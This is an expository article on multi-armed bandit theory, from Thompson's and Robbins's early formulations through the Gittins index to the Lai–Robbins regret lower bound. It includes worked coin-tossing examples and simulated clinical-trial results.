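# Multi-armed bandit theory and the explore–exploit tradeoff

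## How Thompson and Robbins posed the problem

A multi-armed bandit is a problem in probability and statistics in which a player repeatedly chooses among several options, trying to collect as much reward as possible. Each option gives a random reward from a distribution the player doesn't know, and the player sees only the reward from the chosen option. Choosing the option that has done best so far ("exploiting") earns reward now, while trying the others ("exploring") provides information that may be worth more later. Because the player can choose only one option per turn, doing more of one means doing less of the other.

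Statisticians came to the problem through medical trials. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, lists later uses in online advertising, pricing, recommender systems and the search for natural resources. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine. In the 1950s Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, who studied how animals and people learn, commissioned a machine with two levers for their human subjects. According to Jacko, the phrase "two-armed bandit" first appeared in a 1956 paper by Bradt and colleagues, where it described a game in which the player knows the two success rates but not which lever has which.

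### Two coins and some definitions

A player has 10,000 tosses to divide between two coins. One coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, but the player knows neither probability. Each head gives a reward of 1 and each tail gives 0. Each coin is an *arm*. An *allocation rule*, or policy, uses the record of past plays and rewards to pick the next arm. The *gap* of an arm, written Δ, is the best arm's mean reward minus its own, so the worse coin has a gap of 0.1.

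A player who knew which coin was better would toss only that coin and expect 6,000 heads. A rule's *regret* is its expected shortfall from that total. Choosing a coin at random each time yields 5,500 heads on average, a regret of 500. This equals the gap between the coins' probabilities of heads times the expected number of tosses of the worse coin (0.1 × 5,000). With more arms, regret is the sum of each arm's gap from the best arm times its expected number of plays.

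One simple rule is to toss each coin once and from then on always toss the one with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better coin starts with tails and the worse one with heads. The better coin's average is then 0, while the worse coin's average always stays above 0 because it includes a head. The player never tosses the better coin again and loses about 1,000. This possibility adds about 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 to the rule's regret.

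How much exploring is worthwhile depends on how many plays remain, and on the last toss it is worth nothing. The *horizon*, n, is the number of plays over which rewards count. It is 10,000 for the coins, but in other versions of the problem it is unknown or infinite. With an infinite horizon, many rules earn an infinite total, so their totals can't be used to rank them. One remedy is *geometric discounting*, which weights the reward at step t by γ to the power t, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a head a hundred tosses from now counts for about 0.37 of a head now.

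The player may also start with beliefs about an arm's unknown mean. The *prior* is the probability distribution that describes these beliefs before any of the arm's rewards come in, and the *posterior* is the prior updated on those rewards by Bayes' rule. A uniform prior treats every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s heads and f tails, the posterior is Beta(s+1, f+1), whose density is proportional to x^s(1−x)^f. More tosses make the posterior narrower.

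### What "independence" can mean

Four different assumptions go by this name, and the theorems of the field do not all need the same ones.

Successive rewards of one arm are independent if earlier tosses of a coin don't change the chance of heads on the next toss. A slot machine that pays out only after a long losing streak violates this. Rewards of different arms are independent if knowing the result of coin A on toss 50 doesn't change the chance that coin B would have shown heads on toss 50. This second assumption matters less than it seems, because the player never sees both results. As long as the rounds are independent of one another, a link between the coins within a round changes neither the records the player can collect nor the expected total.

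Independence of priors is a property of the player's beliefs, not of the coins themselves. The priors are independent if learning the exact bias of one coin would not change the player's opinion of the other. Priors for two coins from the same doubtful mint would not be independent. The statistician J. V. Howard argues that beliefs about two success rates should usually be linked. He gives the example of investigators who compare how common a virus is in English and Scottish cattle herds. A high rate in one country would surely raise their estimate for the other.

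Finally, an arm may be *frozen*, which means its state doesn't change while nobody plays it. A coin in a drawer is frozen because it keeps its bias, but a machine that rusts when idle is not. For a Bayesian player, an arm's state is the posterior on it, so this assumption is tied to the one about priors. If the priors on coins A and B are linked, tossing A also changes the posterior on B, so B is not frozen.

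### Thompson's rule

William R. Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, published the first statement of the problem in *Biometrika* in 1933, in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another...* He considered a choice between two treatments. The usual trial fixes the number of patients, splits them equally between the treatments at random, and analyses the results once at the end. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026) object in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* that patients in such a trial go on receiving a treatment even if early data show it to be clearly inferior.

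Thompson wanted to use "data, however meagre, as a guide to action" when someone has to act before more can be collected. In the passage Jacko quotes, Thompson adds that no number of observations ever removes the objection to acting on incomplete evidence. So there is no natural sample size at which to stop merely collecting data and start deciding, and it makes sense to use the evidence to choose treatments from early on. Thompson thought this would matter most where data accumulate slowly or the individuals being treated are valuable.

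Thompson's proposal, which he restated in a second paper in 1935, starts from P, the posterior probability that treatment 1 is better than treatment 2. He proposed giving treatment 1 a share f(P) of the patients, where f increases with P, instead of treating the two alike up to some point and then dropping one entirely. Treatment 2 gets the remaining share, 1 − f(P), which by symmetry equals f(Q), where Q = 1 − P. The probability that a patient gets treatment 1 when treatment 2 is better is Q·f(P), and the probability of the opposite error is P·f(Q). Thompson asked that these two risks be equal. Since P + Q = 1, the only solution to Q·f(P) = P·(1 − f(P)) is f(P) = P, so each treatment's share of patients equals the probability that it is the better one.

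Suppose coin A has given 2 heads in 2 tosses and coin B has given 1 head in 2. With independent uniform priors, the posteriors are Beta(3,1), with density 3x², and Beta(2,2), for which the probability of a value below x is 3x² − 2x³. The chance that A's success rate is the higher one is then

P = ∫₀¹ 3x²(3x² − 2x³) dx = 9/5 − 1 = 0.8.

The next toss goes to A with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.2. If A is tossed, P rises to 0.86 on heads and drops to 0.63 on tails. The allocation changes with each result but never excludes an arm. In the case described above, where the better coin first lands tails and the worse one heads, the same calculation gives the better coin a 1 in 6 chance of the next toss, so it will eventually be tossed again.

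The player can avoid computing the integral by drawing one random value from each posterior and playing the arm with the higher draw. The pair of draws comes from the player's joint beliefs about the two success rates, and P is the probability, under those beliefs, that the first rate exceeds the second, so the first draw is higher with probability exactly P. The same argument holds for ten arms and ten draws, where the integral would be much harder to compute. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes the rule in this form and gives its other name, probability matching. Most people now call it Thompson sampling.

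Thompson did not prove that his rule was optimal. Its equal-risk condition is a symmetry requirement and does not measure how many patients are cured in total. The two risks add up to 2PQ, which is 0.32 when P = 0.8, whereas giving the next patient the leading treatment would carry a risk of only 0.2. Thompson's split is worse for that patient whenever the evidence favors either treatment, so any justification has to come from what later patients gain from the extra information, which the 1935 derivation does not count. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) notes that when the priors are known and rewards are discounted, Gittins's rule is optimal and Thompson's is not. *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2019) cites proofs from 2012 and 2013, about eighty years after Thompson proposed the rule, that give it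 a different kind of guarantee, for success-or-failure arms over a long run of plays.

The uniform priors are a separate weakness, at least in medicine. They make a response rate of 95% as likely beforehand as one of 50%, and they give the difference between the two treatments a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points. As Sokolova and colleagues point out, real differences between a new drug and the standard one are often a few percentage points. Two uniform priors therefore amount to a strong and mostly false expectation that the treatments differ a great deal. The rule does not depend on uniform priors, and a player with better prior information can use that instead.

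### Robbins's problem

Peter Whittle, who later worked on the problem at Cambridge, used to say that it had so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone proposed dropping it over Germany as a weapon of intellectual sabotage. Kelly repeats the remark in *Peter Whittle, 1927-2021*.

Herbert Robbins, a topologist turned statistician, took up the problem in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in November 1951, apparently without knowing of Thompson's work. The printed version, *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952), lists eleven references, none by Thompson, and does not use the word "bandit". Robbins came to the problem from sampling theory. Abraham Wald's sequential analysis had recently freed statisticians from fixing the size of a sample in advance. Robbins wanted them to be free to vary its composition too, using earlier observations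 to choose which population to sample next.

The task is to draw n observations from two populations so that their expected sum is as large as possible. There is no prior and no discounting. There is also no terminal decision, so the player never has to declare which population is better or estimate the difference, and "the whole problem lies in deciding how to draw the sample". Robbins thought many practical situations resembled this problem more than a hypothesis test, and saw in the problem "the general question of how we learn—or should learn—from past experience".

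A Bayesian can average a rule's performance over the prior to get one number. Robbins used no prior, so he had to look at the loss for every possible pair of coins, and a rule that does well on one pair may do badly on another.

He began with a very simple rule. Pick the first coin at random; after heads, toss the same coin again, and after tails, switch. Let the coins have success probabilities p and q. A run on the first coin lasts until its first tail, which takes 1/(1−p) tosses on average, and a run on the second takes 1/(1−q). One run on each makes a cycle containing exactly two tails, so the long-run share of heads is 1 minus two divided by the average length of a cycle, which works out as

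(p + q − 2pq) / (2 − p − q).

For the coins with 0.6 and 0.5, the runs last 2.5 and 2 tosses on average. A cycle of 4.5 tosses has an average of 2.5 heads, a rate of 0.5556. Over 10,000 tosses, the player gets about 444 fewer heads than by always tossing the better coin, compared with 500 fewer for random choice. The improvement is small because the rule uses only the last toss. After 9,000 tosses, the player could tell almost for certain from the record which coin is better, but the rule still chooses the worse one about 44% of the time.

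Robbins also worked out the worst case for the switching rule. Its long-run loss per toss is greatest, at 3 − 2√2 (about 0.172), when one coin never lands heads and the other does so with probability 2 − √2 (about 0.586). Random choice does worst when one coin always lands heads and the other never does, losing 0.5 per toss. The switching rule has no long-run loss on that pair, since it reaches the good coin by the second toss and never leaves it.

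Robbins showed that a single rule can bring the average loss down to zero, whatever the coins. Before play begins, the player fixes two lists of turns that have no turn in common. The player must toss coin A on the turns in the first list and coin B on those in the second. On all other turns, the player tosses whichever coin has the higher average so far. Both lists go on forever but have density zero, which means that the share of the first n turns that belong to either list shrinks towards zero as n grows. For example, the list for A could be the square numbers (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), and the list for B could be the numbers one above a square (2, 5, 10, 17 and so on).

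Because both lists are endless, the player tosses each coin infinitely often. By the strong law of large numbers, each coin's average then converges to its true success rate with probability 1. If the rates differ, the better coin's average eventually stays ahead, and from then on the worse coin gets only its forced tosses. Those make up a vanishing share of the total, so the average reward per toss tends to the better coin's rate. If the rates are equal, the choice of coin doesn't affect the long-run average. The proof needs no prior and no knowledge of the gap between the rates, and Robbins stated the result for any two populations that have means, not just for coins. Lai and Siegmund (2018) report in *Herbert Robbins* that control engineers later adopted the scheme as "certainty equivalence control with forcing", and they describe a variant in which the forced turns go to whichever arm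 has had fewer plays.

With the squares as the lists, the forced tosses in a game of 10,000 lose only about 10 heads. The other turns can lose more. The lists guarantee each coin only about a hundred tosses by the end, and the difference between two averages of a hundred tosses each has a standard error of about 0.07, not far below the gap of 0.1, so the wrong coin can lead for a long time. Longer lists would correct the mistake sooner but lose more heads to forced tosses. Robbins's argument doesn't show when the better coin will take the lead for good, or how to choose the lists. It shows only that regret grows more slowly than n, which is true of regret proportional to n/log n as well as regret that hardly grows.

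Robbins posed a sharper question and left it open. For a fixed number of tosses, n, each rule has a pair of coins on which its average loss per toss is greatest. Robbins asked which rule makes this worst loss as small as possible, and φ(n) is the loss under that rule. With a single toss there is nothing to learn from, so the player can do no better than choose at random, and φ(1) = 1/2. For larger n, Robbins wrote only that it would be interesting to know the value and a rule that attains it. The forced-sampling theorem does not answer this, because it takes one pair of coins and lets n grow, while here the worst pair may change with n. Coins that differ widely are easy to tell apart, and confusing coins that hardly differ loses little, so the greatest loss comes from pairs with a moderate difference, which shrinks as n grows. Later statisticians found that φ(n) falls in proportion to 1/√n.

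## The Gittins index, the optimal rule under discounting

A player who has a prior on each arm and discounts rewards geometrically can rank rules by their expected discounted total reward, which defines what makes a rule optimal. Robbins used no prior, so he had no single number for ranking rules. John Gittins and D. M. Jones presented an optimal rule for the discounted problem at a meeting in Budapest in 1972 and published it in 1974. Gittins gave a fuller account in 1979. The rule calculates a number for each arm, the *Gittins index*, from that arm's state alone and plays the arm with the highest index.

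Few people had expected the answer to be so simple. In *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, Weber repeats Peter Whittle's story about an eminent colleague who heard someone suggest that the problem had been solved and replied that it was "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

### The setting and the size of the problem

The Gittins index theorem assumes that the player has a known, independent prior on each arm and plays exactly one arm at each step, while the others don't change. Play continues forever, with geometric discounting. For example, if an arm is a coin whose probability of heads has a Beta(a, b) posterior, the player expects heads on the next toss with probability a/(a+b), the posterior mean. The posterior becomes Beta(a+1, b) after heads and Beta(a, b+1) after tails. The theorem also covers arms that involve no learning, such as a half-finished job, as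 long as the reward depends only on the state of the arm being played and that state changes only when the arm is played.

In principle, dynamic programming solves the problem. Write V for the best expected total from the current states x₁, …, x_K, r for an arm's expected reward in its current state, and x_i′ for the state of arm i after one more play. Then

V(x₁, …, x_K) = max over i of { r(x_i) + γ · E[V(x₁, …, x_i′, …, x_K)] }.

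The player picks a date so distant that later rewards hardly count, and works backwards from it through every combination of states. But n arms with m possible states each have m to the power n combinations, as Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014) point out in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, so the work grows quickly with the number of arms. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, give a formula for the number of calculations when the arms are coins with uniform priors. With a cut-off at 100 steps, two coins take about 3.8 million calculations, three take 1.1 billion and four take 171 billion. With the index theorem, any number of coins takes about 4,900, because one table of indices works for all of them.

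### Two definitions of the index

The first definition is a rate of return. The player commits to one arm for a while and chooses a *stopping time* τ, a rule for when to stop that uses only the results so far. The index is the best achievable ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time:

G = sup over τ ≥ 1 of E[Σ_{t<τ} γ^t r_t] / E[Σ_{t<τ} γ^t].

The second definition compares the arm with a sure income. Suppose the player can either take a payment λ at every step forever, or play the arm first and switch to the payment later. The arm is worth trying only if λ is low enough, and the index is the λ at which the player is indifferent between the two options.

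The two forms give the same number. Playing until τ brings in E[Σ_{t<τ} γ^t r_t] and gives up payments worth λ · E[Σ_{t<τ} γ^t]. The player is indifferent when the best stopping time makes the difference exactly zero, which happens when the best ratio equals λ. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the second form to Bradt and colleagues, who in 1956 solved the case of one unknown arm against one known arm over a fixed number of plays. Gittins and Jones later showed that, under discounting, the same comparison with a sure payment settles the choice among any number of unknown arms.

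### Some values

Take a coin with a uniform prior and let γ = 0.9. A player who tosses once and stops gets a ratio of 0.5, the coin's mean. Tossing until the first tail is better, because the run tends to be long when the coin is good and short when it is bad. Under a uniform prior, the first t tosses are all heads with probability 1/(t+1). Counting tosses from 0, the player reaches toss t with that probability, and reaches it and gets a head with probability 1/(t+2). The ratio is therefore

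Σ γ^t/(t+2) ÷ Σ γ^t/(t+1) = 1.732 ÷ 2.558 = 0.677.

The best stopping time raises this to 0.7029. The player stops as soon as the index falls below its starting value. This happens if either of the first two tosses is a tail, but after two heads the player continues even if the third toss is a tail, because Beta(3,2) has an index of 0.7072. An untested coin is therefore worth choosing over one known to land heads 70% of the time. Its index is higher for a more patient player. Villar and colleagues put it at 0.8699 for γ = 0.99.

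The index can favor the arm with the lower mean. Suppose one coin has given 1 head and 2 tails, and another 5 heads and 6 tails. From uniform priors, their posteriors are Beta(2,3), with mean 0.400, and Beta(6,7), with mean 0.462. At γ = 0.9 their indices are 0.5163 and 0.5156, so the player should toss the first coin. It looks worse, but the player knows less about it, and will drop it quickly if it turns out to be bad. (Weber's slides print the means as 3/7 and 7/15, which would be right if the table listed heads and tails. Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, label the cells of their own table by Beta parameters and get the same value for Beta(2,3).)

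*A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) proves that, for normally distributed beliefs, the index approaches a quantile of the player's distribution for the arm's mean as γ approaches 1. This quantile is in effect the highest mean that is still plausible.

### Weber's proof

Gittins proved the theorem by an interchange argument, which compares what the player earns from two blocks of plays in either order. *Bandit Processes and Index Policies* (Weber, 2013) illustrates the idea with two jobs on a single machine. One job pays 9 after five steps of work and the other pays 6 after two. Swapping them affects only the earnings from that pair, and the job with the larger r·γ^t/(1−γ^t) should go first, where r is its payment and t its length. With γ = 0.9 the values are 13.0 and 25.6, so the shorter job should go first. The argument is much harder when the arms are random, and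 many people have looked for other proofs. *A Short Proof of the Gittins Index Theorem* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) gives an elementary one for arms with finitely many states, and Weber's own proof uses almost no algebra.

Suppose a casino charges a fixed fee for each play of a single arm, and the player may stop at any time. The *fair charge* is the highest fee at which the player would still agree to play at least once, and it equals the arm's Gittins index. At that fee, the player can at best break even, by playing until the index falls below the fee.

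Now suppose that, whenever this happens, the casino lowers the fee to the arm's current index, so that playing on is again just worthwhile. It never raises the fee when the arm improves, so this *prevailing charge* is the lowest index the arm has had so far. With several arms, each has its own prevailing charge. The player still can't expect a profit, because that would require an expected profit on at least one arm, and no arm offers one. So under any policy, expected discounted rewards can't exceed expected discounted charges.

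The last step is to find the policy that pays the most in charges. Each arm's sequence of charges depends only on what that arm does when played, so the player's choices affect only how the sequences are interleaved. Weber's example has one arm with charges 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and another with 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2. Earlier payments are discounted less, so the total is greatest when the largest charges come first: 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2. Always playing the arm with the highest index produces this order. This policy also earns exactly what it pays, because the player never leaves an arm whose index is above its prevailing charge. Since no policy can earn more than it pays in charges, and none pays more than the index policy, the index policy is optimal.

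Under geometric discounting, delaying an arm by k steps multiplies all its later rewards and fees by the same factor, γ^k, so the delay does not change the arm's fair charge.

The argument extends to problems that don't look like bandits. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, use the example of a searcher who has a prize of 10 in hand and can open two boxes at a cost of 1 each, keeping only the best prize. Box 1 holds 14 with probability 1/2, box 2 holds 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise they are empty. A searcher who could open only one box would pick box 1. A box's index is the prize in hand at which opening it stops being worth the cost, which is 12 for box 1 and 13 for box 2. The index rule therefore opens box 2 first, and box 1 only if box 2 is empty. This order yields 11.4 on average after costs, against 11.3 for the opposite order. Scully and Terenin also list scheduling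 randomly arriving jobs to minimize their average delay among the problems that an index solves exactly.

### Dropping the assumptions

The index rule can fail when the horizon is finite. Suppose two plays remain, without discounting. Arm A gives a reward of 6 on its first play and nothing afterwards. Arm B gives 10 on its second play and nothing on any other. The best average reward per play is 6 for A and 5 for B, so a player following the index starts with A and collects 6 in total, while playing B twice would have given 10. With unlimited time, the player could start with A and still collect both rewards.

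A natural repair is to make the index depend on the number of plays left, by allowing only stopping times within that number. Villar and colleagues tabulate this version without discounting. With 80 plays left, Beta(2,3) has a higher index than Beta(6,6), 0.6552 against 0.6380, although its mean is lower, 0.4 against 0.5. With 40 left, its index is slightly lower, 0.6067 against 0.6075, and on the last play each index is just the mean. Niño-Mora shows in *A Marginal Productivity Index Policy for the Finite-Horizon Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that this index always exists, can be computed efficiently, and approaches the Gittins index as the horizon grows. The example of arms A and B above shows that the rule still isn't optimal in general. Lattimore also gives counterexamples with normally distributed rewards, but proves that in that setting the rule's regret grows only in proportion to the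 logarithm of n.

Lattimore cites Berry and Fristedt's 1985 book for the result that only geometric discounting makes the index policy optimal for every set of arms. Under any other weights, a delay can change the relative weights of an arm's rewards, so the arm's value depends on when the player starts playing it. A finite horizon is a case of non-geometric discounting, with weight 1 on each reward up to step n and 0 afterwards.

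The index rule can be far from optimal when arms are correlated, so that playing one gives information about others. Suppose one of 100 arms pays 1 on every play and the rest pay nothing. A further arm pays only a few millionths, but the exact amount identifies the good arm. The index values this extra arm only for its own tiny rewards, so the rule tries the other arms one by one. With γ = 0.99, this search earns a discounted reward of about 63 on average, while playing the extra arm first earns 99. Scully and Terenin still recommend the index as a heuristic for some correlated problems, notably Bayesian optimization, the search for the maximum of an unknown function that takes substantial resources to evaluate. The index has performed well in experiments on this problem but has not been proved optimal for it.

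In 1988, Whittle called arms that change while idle *restless* and proposed an index for them, again based on comparing an arm with a fixed payment. Villar and colleagues report that some restless arms have no such index, and that playing the arm with the highest index may not be optimal even when every arm has one. Weber and Weiss proved in 1990 that, under certain conditions, this policy becomes optimal in the limit of many arms. Villar and colleagues add that in practice it is often close to optimal with far fewer. The finite-horizon problem is also restless, since the number of plays left falls for every arm, including the idle ones.

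If switching arms has a cost, an arm is worth more to a player who is already playing it, so its value depends on the previous play as well as its own state. Banks and Sundaram proved in 1994 that no index policy is optimal in general when switching is costly.

### Settling on the wrong arm

Even when every assumption holds, the optimal player may never find out which arm is best. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the choice is between a coin with a uniform prior and an arm that always pays 0.5. The coin's index starts at 0.7029. If the first toss lands tails, the index falls to 0.5001, which is still above 0.5, so the player tosses again. A second tail lowers it to 0.3796. The player then switches to the sure arm and never returns, because the coin's index changes only when the coin is tossed.

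In Weber's table, the coin's index drops below 0.5 only once tails lead heads by two. If the coin's true probability of heads is 0.6, a player who stops at that point will eventually abandon it with probability (0.4/0.6)² = 4/9. With γ = 0.99, the player is more persistent and gives up at the start only after three tails in a row, but could still abandon the coin permanently.

The economist Michael Rothschild pointed out in 1974 that a shopkeeper who experiments with two prices and follows the optimal policy may charge the worse price forever. Brezzi and Lai proved in 2000 that such *incomplete learning* is a general feature of discounted bandits.

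Abandoning the coin is a reasonable gamble for someone who discounts. With γ = 0.9, the whole future counts as much as 10 plays at full weight, so a player stuck with an arm that is worse by 0.1 loses at most one discounted head. A player who counts 10,000 tosses equally would lose nearly 1,000 heads. The probability of getting stuck is 4/9, so the average loss is about 440 heads, roughly what Robbins's switching rule loses on coins with heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5.

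### Treating patients and proving that a treatment works

Villar and colleagues simulated the use of the index in a clinical trial. Their main example has 148 patients, a control treatment that succeeds 30% of the time and a new one that succeeds 50%. They ran 10,000 simulated trials for each rule and recorded its *power*, the probability that the trial ends with statistically significant evidence for the better treatment.

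| Allocation rule | Patients on better treatment | Average successes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization | 50% | 59.2 | 0.81 |
| Thompson's rule (damped) | 69% | 64.9 | 0.80 |
| Gittins index | 86% | 70.2 | 0.36 |
| Finite-horizon index | 88% | 70.7 | 0.28 |

Giving everyone the better treatment would produce 74 successes on average, so the Gittins index comes within 4 of the maximum, even though it isn't exactly optimal for a trial with a fixed number of patients. It abandoned the better treatment in only 0.35% of trials. The power is low because the control treatment gets only about 19 patients, too few to establish how much worse it is. The control's measured success rate is also biased downwards, averaging 23% instead of 30%, because a treatment that starts with bad luck gets no more patients and its measured rate can't recover.

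For trials with several new treatments, the researchers' remedy is to give every Kth patient the control, where K is the number of arms, and use the index to allocate the rest. They tried this with 423 patients and four treatments, only one of which was better than the control. Equal randomization had a power of 0.81 and produced 148 successes, while the plain index had a power of 0.43 and produced 198. The mixed design beat equal randomization on both measures, with a power of 0.93 and 182 successes.

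For a rare disease, the trial may include a large share of all patients, so the case for putting trial patients first is stronger. In a simulated trial with 80 patients and four treatments, the index raised average successes from 36.0 to 41.6, but its statistical power was 0.002, compared with 0.30 for equal randomization.

As of 2015, Villar and colleagues knew of no real trial that had used a bandit rule. One practical obstacle is that the index needs each patient's result before the next patient is treated. Another is disagreement about the goal. In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, a statistician who has worked on bandits since a 1971 doctoral thesis still calls them ideal models for trials, but recalls that clinical researchers "strongly disagreed".

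## The Lai–Robbins lower bound on regret

Robbins's forced-sampling rule has regret that grows more slowly than n, but his argument does not establish how slowly regret can grow. Three decades later, he and Tze Leung Lai addressed that question in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (1985). They proved that any rule that does reasonably well on every set of arms must eventually have regret of at least a certain multiple of ln n. They also found the exact multiple and gave a rule that attains it.

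### Measuring evidence

The multiple depends on how hard it is to tell an inferior arm from the best one. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and the player wonders whether the probability is 0.6. A head is 1.2 times as likely from a 0.6 coin as from a 0.5 coin, and a tail is 0.8 times as likely. In natural logarithms, each head counts 0.182 in favor of 0.6 and each tail counts 0.223 against it. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the evidence against 0.6 grows by an average of (0.223 − 0.182)/2, or about 0.0204, per toss.

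This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the first distribution to the second. For coins with success probabilities p and q, it is

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

After 100 tosses of the 0.5 coin, the typical record is about 8 times as likely under 0.5 as under 0.6, and after 451 tosses it is about 10,000 times as likely. For normally distributed rewards with the same variance σ², the divergence is Δ²/(2σ²), so halving the gap Δ quadruples the number of pulls needed to tell two arms apart.

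### The theorem

For every uniformly good rule (defined below), with R_n as the regret after n plays,

lim inf R_n / ln n ≥ Σ Δ_i / KL(arm i, best arm), as n → ∞,

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. The result follows from a bound on plays: on average, each inferior arm must receive at least about ln n / KL(arm i, best arm) of them.

There is no prior and no discounting, and n tends to infinity. Each arm's rewards are independent draws from a distribution in a known family, such as coin flips or normal distributions with a known variance. The player doesn't know the one parameter that specifies each arm's distribution. The parameters can vary separately, so learning one arm's parameter rules out no values for the others. The family must contain distributions with a mean just above that of the best arm, and the divergence must be finite and change continuously as that mean changes.

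In *Explore First, Exploit Next*, Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2018) prove a version of the bound for any class of reward distributions. It replaces the divergence from the inferior arm to the best arm with the smallest divergence from the inferior arm to any distribution in the class whose mean is higher than the best arm's. A larger class may contain such distributions that are harder to tell from the inferior arm's, so a player who knows less about the form of the rewards can face a higher bound.

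The theorem can't cover every rule. A player who always tosses coin A has no regret if A is the better coin, so no positive lower bound holds for that rule on that pair of coins. If the coins are swapped, the same player's regret grows by 0.1 per toss. Lai and Robbins exclude such rules by requiring that regret grow more slowly than n^a for every a > 0, whatever the arms' parameters. A rule that meets this condition is *uniformly good*. The condition is strict enough to exclude Robbins's forced sampling with the square numbers, which tosses the worse coin at least about √n times.

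### The proof

Suppose coin A has success probability 0.6 and coin B has 0.5. Now suppose instead that B has 0.61 and A is unchanged. B is then the better coin, so a uniformly good rule must toss it almost every time. For any a > 0, the rule tosses A fewer than n^a times on average once n is large. By Markov's inequality, the probability that B gets only a few hundred tosses out of a very large n is then at most about n^a/n, which is close to 1/n for small a.

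The rule chooses using only the record so far, so given the same record, it makes each choice with the same probability in both worlds. A's results are also equally likely in both, so the probability of a whole record differs only because of B's results. In the original world, each toss of B adds an average of KL(0.5, 0.61) ≈ 0.0248 to the log-likelihood ratio in favor of that world. A typical record with m tosses of B is therefore about e^(0.0248m) times as likely in the original world as in the altered one.

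If m is below 90% of ln n / 0.0248, this factor is at most about n^0.9. The probability of so few tosses of B is at most about n^(a−1) in the altered world, so it is at most about n^(a−0.1) in the original world. This bound goes to zero if a is below 0.1. The evidence in a particular record varies around its average, but by the law of large numbers this variation doesn't affect the limit.

The argument also works with any fraction below 1 in place of 90%, and any probability above 0.6 in place of 0.61. As the fraction approaches 1 and the probability approaches 0.6, the required number of tosses rises to ln n / KL(0.5, 0.6). At n = 10,000, the alternative of 0.61 gives 371 tosses and the limit gives 451. With more arms, the same argument applies to each inferior arm. Multiplying each arm's required plays by its gap and adding the results gives the theorem.

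The logarithm comes from the loss caused by dropping an arm by mistake. Suppose a rule drops B after 100 tosses, when the evidence against it is typically about 8 to 1. If B were in fact slightly better than A, the rule would drop it roughly one time in eight and then lose a little on every later toss, so its regret would be proportional to n. To avoid this, the probability of the mistake must shrink almost as fast as 1/n, which requires evidence of about ln n on a log scale.

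Garivier and colleagues shorten the proof with a single inequality. Let Z be any quantity between 0 and 1 that the player can calculate from the record, such as the share of tosses that went to B, and let E and E′ be averages in the original and altered worlds. If each arm's expected number of plays in the original world is multiplied by that arm's divergence between the two worlds, the sum over all arms is at least KL(E[Z], E′[Z]). Only B changes, so only B's term in the sum is nonzero. B's share is close to 0 in the original world and close to 1 in the altered one, so the lower bound is about ln n.

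### What the bound gives for the two coins

With 10,000 tosses, ln n is 9.21. Dividing by 0.0204 gives 451 tosses of the worse coin, and multiplying by the gap of 0.1 gives a regret of about 45. Robbins's switching rule has a regret of 444 on the same coins. Making ten times as many tosses adds only about 11 to the bound.

But 45 is only the leading term of a bound that holds in the limit, and a rule can lose less than that at n = 10,000. *Two-Armed Bandit Problem, Data Processing, and Parallel Version of the Mirror Descent* (Kolnogorov, Nazin and Shiyan, 2017) describes one such rule, which W. Vogel analyzed in 1960. The player tosses the coins in turn until one is ahead by more than about 0.292√n heads, then tosses only the leader. For 10,000 tosses, this means a lead of 30. The better coin gains 0.1 heads per pair of tosses, so reaching that lead takes about 300 pairs and loses about 30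 heads. The probability that the worse coin reaches it first is about 5 in a million.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the threshold depends on n, and for a fixed pair of coins the rule's regret grows in proportion to √n. It reaches the Lai–Robbins term by about n = 30,000 and exceeds it after that.

The regret of a rule that attains the bound in the limit can also stay below it for a long time. Garivier and colleagues ran Thompson sampling on six arms with success probabilities between 0.005 and 0.05, and its regret stayed below the Lai–Robbins bound over any horizon they could usefully plot. They show that the next term in the bound is negative and of order ln ln n. This term is not negligible at n = 10,000, where ln ln n is 2.2 and ln n is 9.2. They also prove that regret grows almost linearly at first, while the player has too little evidence to prefer any arm. They expect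 this phase to last roughly the number of arms divided by the divergence, which is about 100 tosses for the two coins.

### The worst case and Robbins's question

When the gap is small, the Lai–Robbins term can far exceed the largest possible regret at a given n. For two coins near 0.5 with a gap of 0.001, the term is about 4,600 at n = 10,000, although tossing the worse coin every time would lose only 10. This can happen because the theorem describes regret for fixed arms as n grows. Robbins's question about φ(n) instead concerns the worst arms for a fixed n.

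The loss is largest when the gap is of order 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 tosses, and smaller when the gap is much wider or much narrower. Even if the player tossed each coin 5,000 times, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of 0.01. The player therefore can't reliably find the better coin in time, and a sizeable share of the tosses goes to the worse one. When a constant share of the n tosses each lose about 1/√n, the total loss is of order √n.

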